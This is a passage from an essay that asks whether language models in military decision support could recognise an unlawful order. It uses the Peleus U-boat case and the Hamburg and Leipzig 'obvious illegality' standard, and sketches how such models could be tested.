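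The gap partly reflects AI companies' priorities. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, point out that the tests these companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. They add that fixed sets of questions reveal little about behaviour in a hierarchy under time pressure.

A useful test would give a model the four versions of Eck's order and pair each with a lawful counterpart. In the counterpart to the version with Lenz's notes, the submarine has taken the survivors aboard and the commander orders the crew to sink the empty rafts. The order is worded the same in both, so a model that relies only on the wording must get one of them wrong. The tester should change the names and details, because the *Peleus* case may be in the model's training data. The prompt should ask what the officer needs to know before carrying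 out the order, because asking whether the order is lawful hints at the answer.

### When different systems hold different facts

The crew below deck on U-86 saw none of the firing but could work out the target because they knew about the survivors. A system given only a bearing and a range, like a gunner inside a turret, lacks that knowledge and cannot recognise the order as unlawful, however capable it is. If it also receives the log, it can make the same inference as the crew.

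Armed forces could easily divide the facts among several programs without meaning to. Shoker and Dorsey describe language models as one part of a larger collection of military AI, and report that the United States used them to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. If U-852 had used one program to keep the log, another to transcribe interrogations and a third to assign floating objects to the guns, together they would have held everything Lenz knew, but none could have recognised the order on its own. People on a small submarine overcome such divisions by talking and overhearing, as the men of U-86 did, but a program gets only the information its designers arrange for other programs to pass to it.

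Letting the model search the log solves only part of the problem. An order to destroy debris gives the model little reason to look for a sinking, so the designers would have to make it search automatically before every attack and choose how far back it searches. That night, a search of the previous day's entries would have found the sinking of the *Peleus*, but the last survivors were on their rafts for 38 days and drifted far from the recorded position. The search would have to cover weeks of entries and an area that grows with the time since each sinking.

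A commander could also withhold facts on purpose. Patzig sent most of his crew below before the firing. A commander today could give the model coordinates but not the log. The model would then miss the crime even if its reasoning was sound, and withholding the log would be evidence that the commander knew it would reveal the crime.

### Applying the Hamburg standard to a model

Stevenson's test was that the illegality must have been obvious to "the most rudimentary intelligence". Applying it to a model that could not have known about the survivors would be unreasonable. The model would need the order, the record of the recent sinking, any reports about people in the water and what they were doing, and enough information about the aim to tell what the shots would hit. It would not need a copy of the Geneva Conventions or Eck's reasons.

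With Lenz's notes, a model has all of this information, and if it treats the order as routine, it falls below the Hamburg standard. With only the bare order, the same answer would be incautious, but the model would not have failed to recognise an unlawful order. The log alone is an intermediate case, because the model cannot be sure that anyone is alive but has enough information to raise the possibility. If it does not ask about the crew, it has missed something that an ordinary sailor would have thought of.

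One objection is that "obvious" describes a human reaction. A sailor who hears men shouting in the dark may feel outrage before he thinks about any rule, while a model reading a transcript may have no such reaction. A model's abilities are also uneven in ways that a person's usually aren't. Someone who could answer 95% of the questions in a law of war examination would be very unlikely to overlook men on a raft, but a model might.

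This objection is correct about evidence. The Leipzig judges could infer what Dithmar and Boldt knew from what everyone knew, because the two men had much the same minds and experience as other people. That inference does not work for a model, so the fact that any sailor would recognise an order does not show that a model would. Someone has to test the model on orders of this kind.

The objection does not justify a lower standard for a model. The main argument against holding a slow-witted sailor to an objective test is that punishing him may be unfair, and nobody proposes to imprison a language model. The people on the rafts are in the same danger whether a sailor or a program receives the order. If a model cannot infer from Lenz's notes that the order would kill them, it does not meet the standard, however difficult the inference was.
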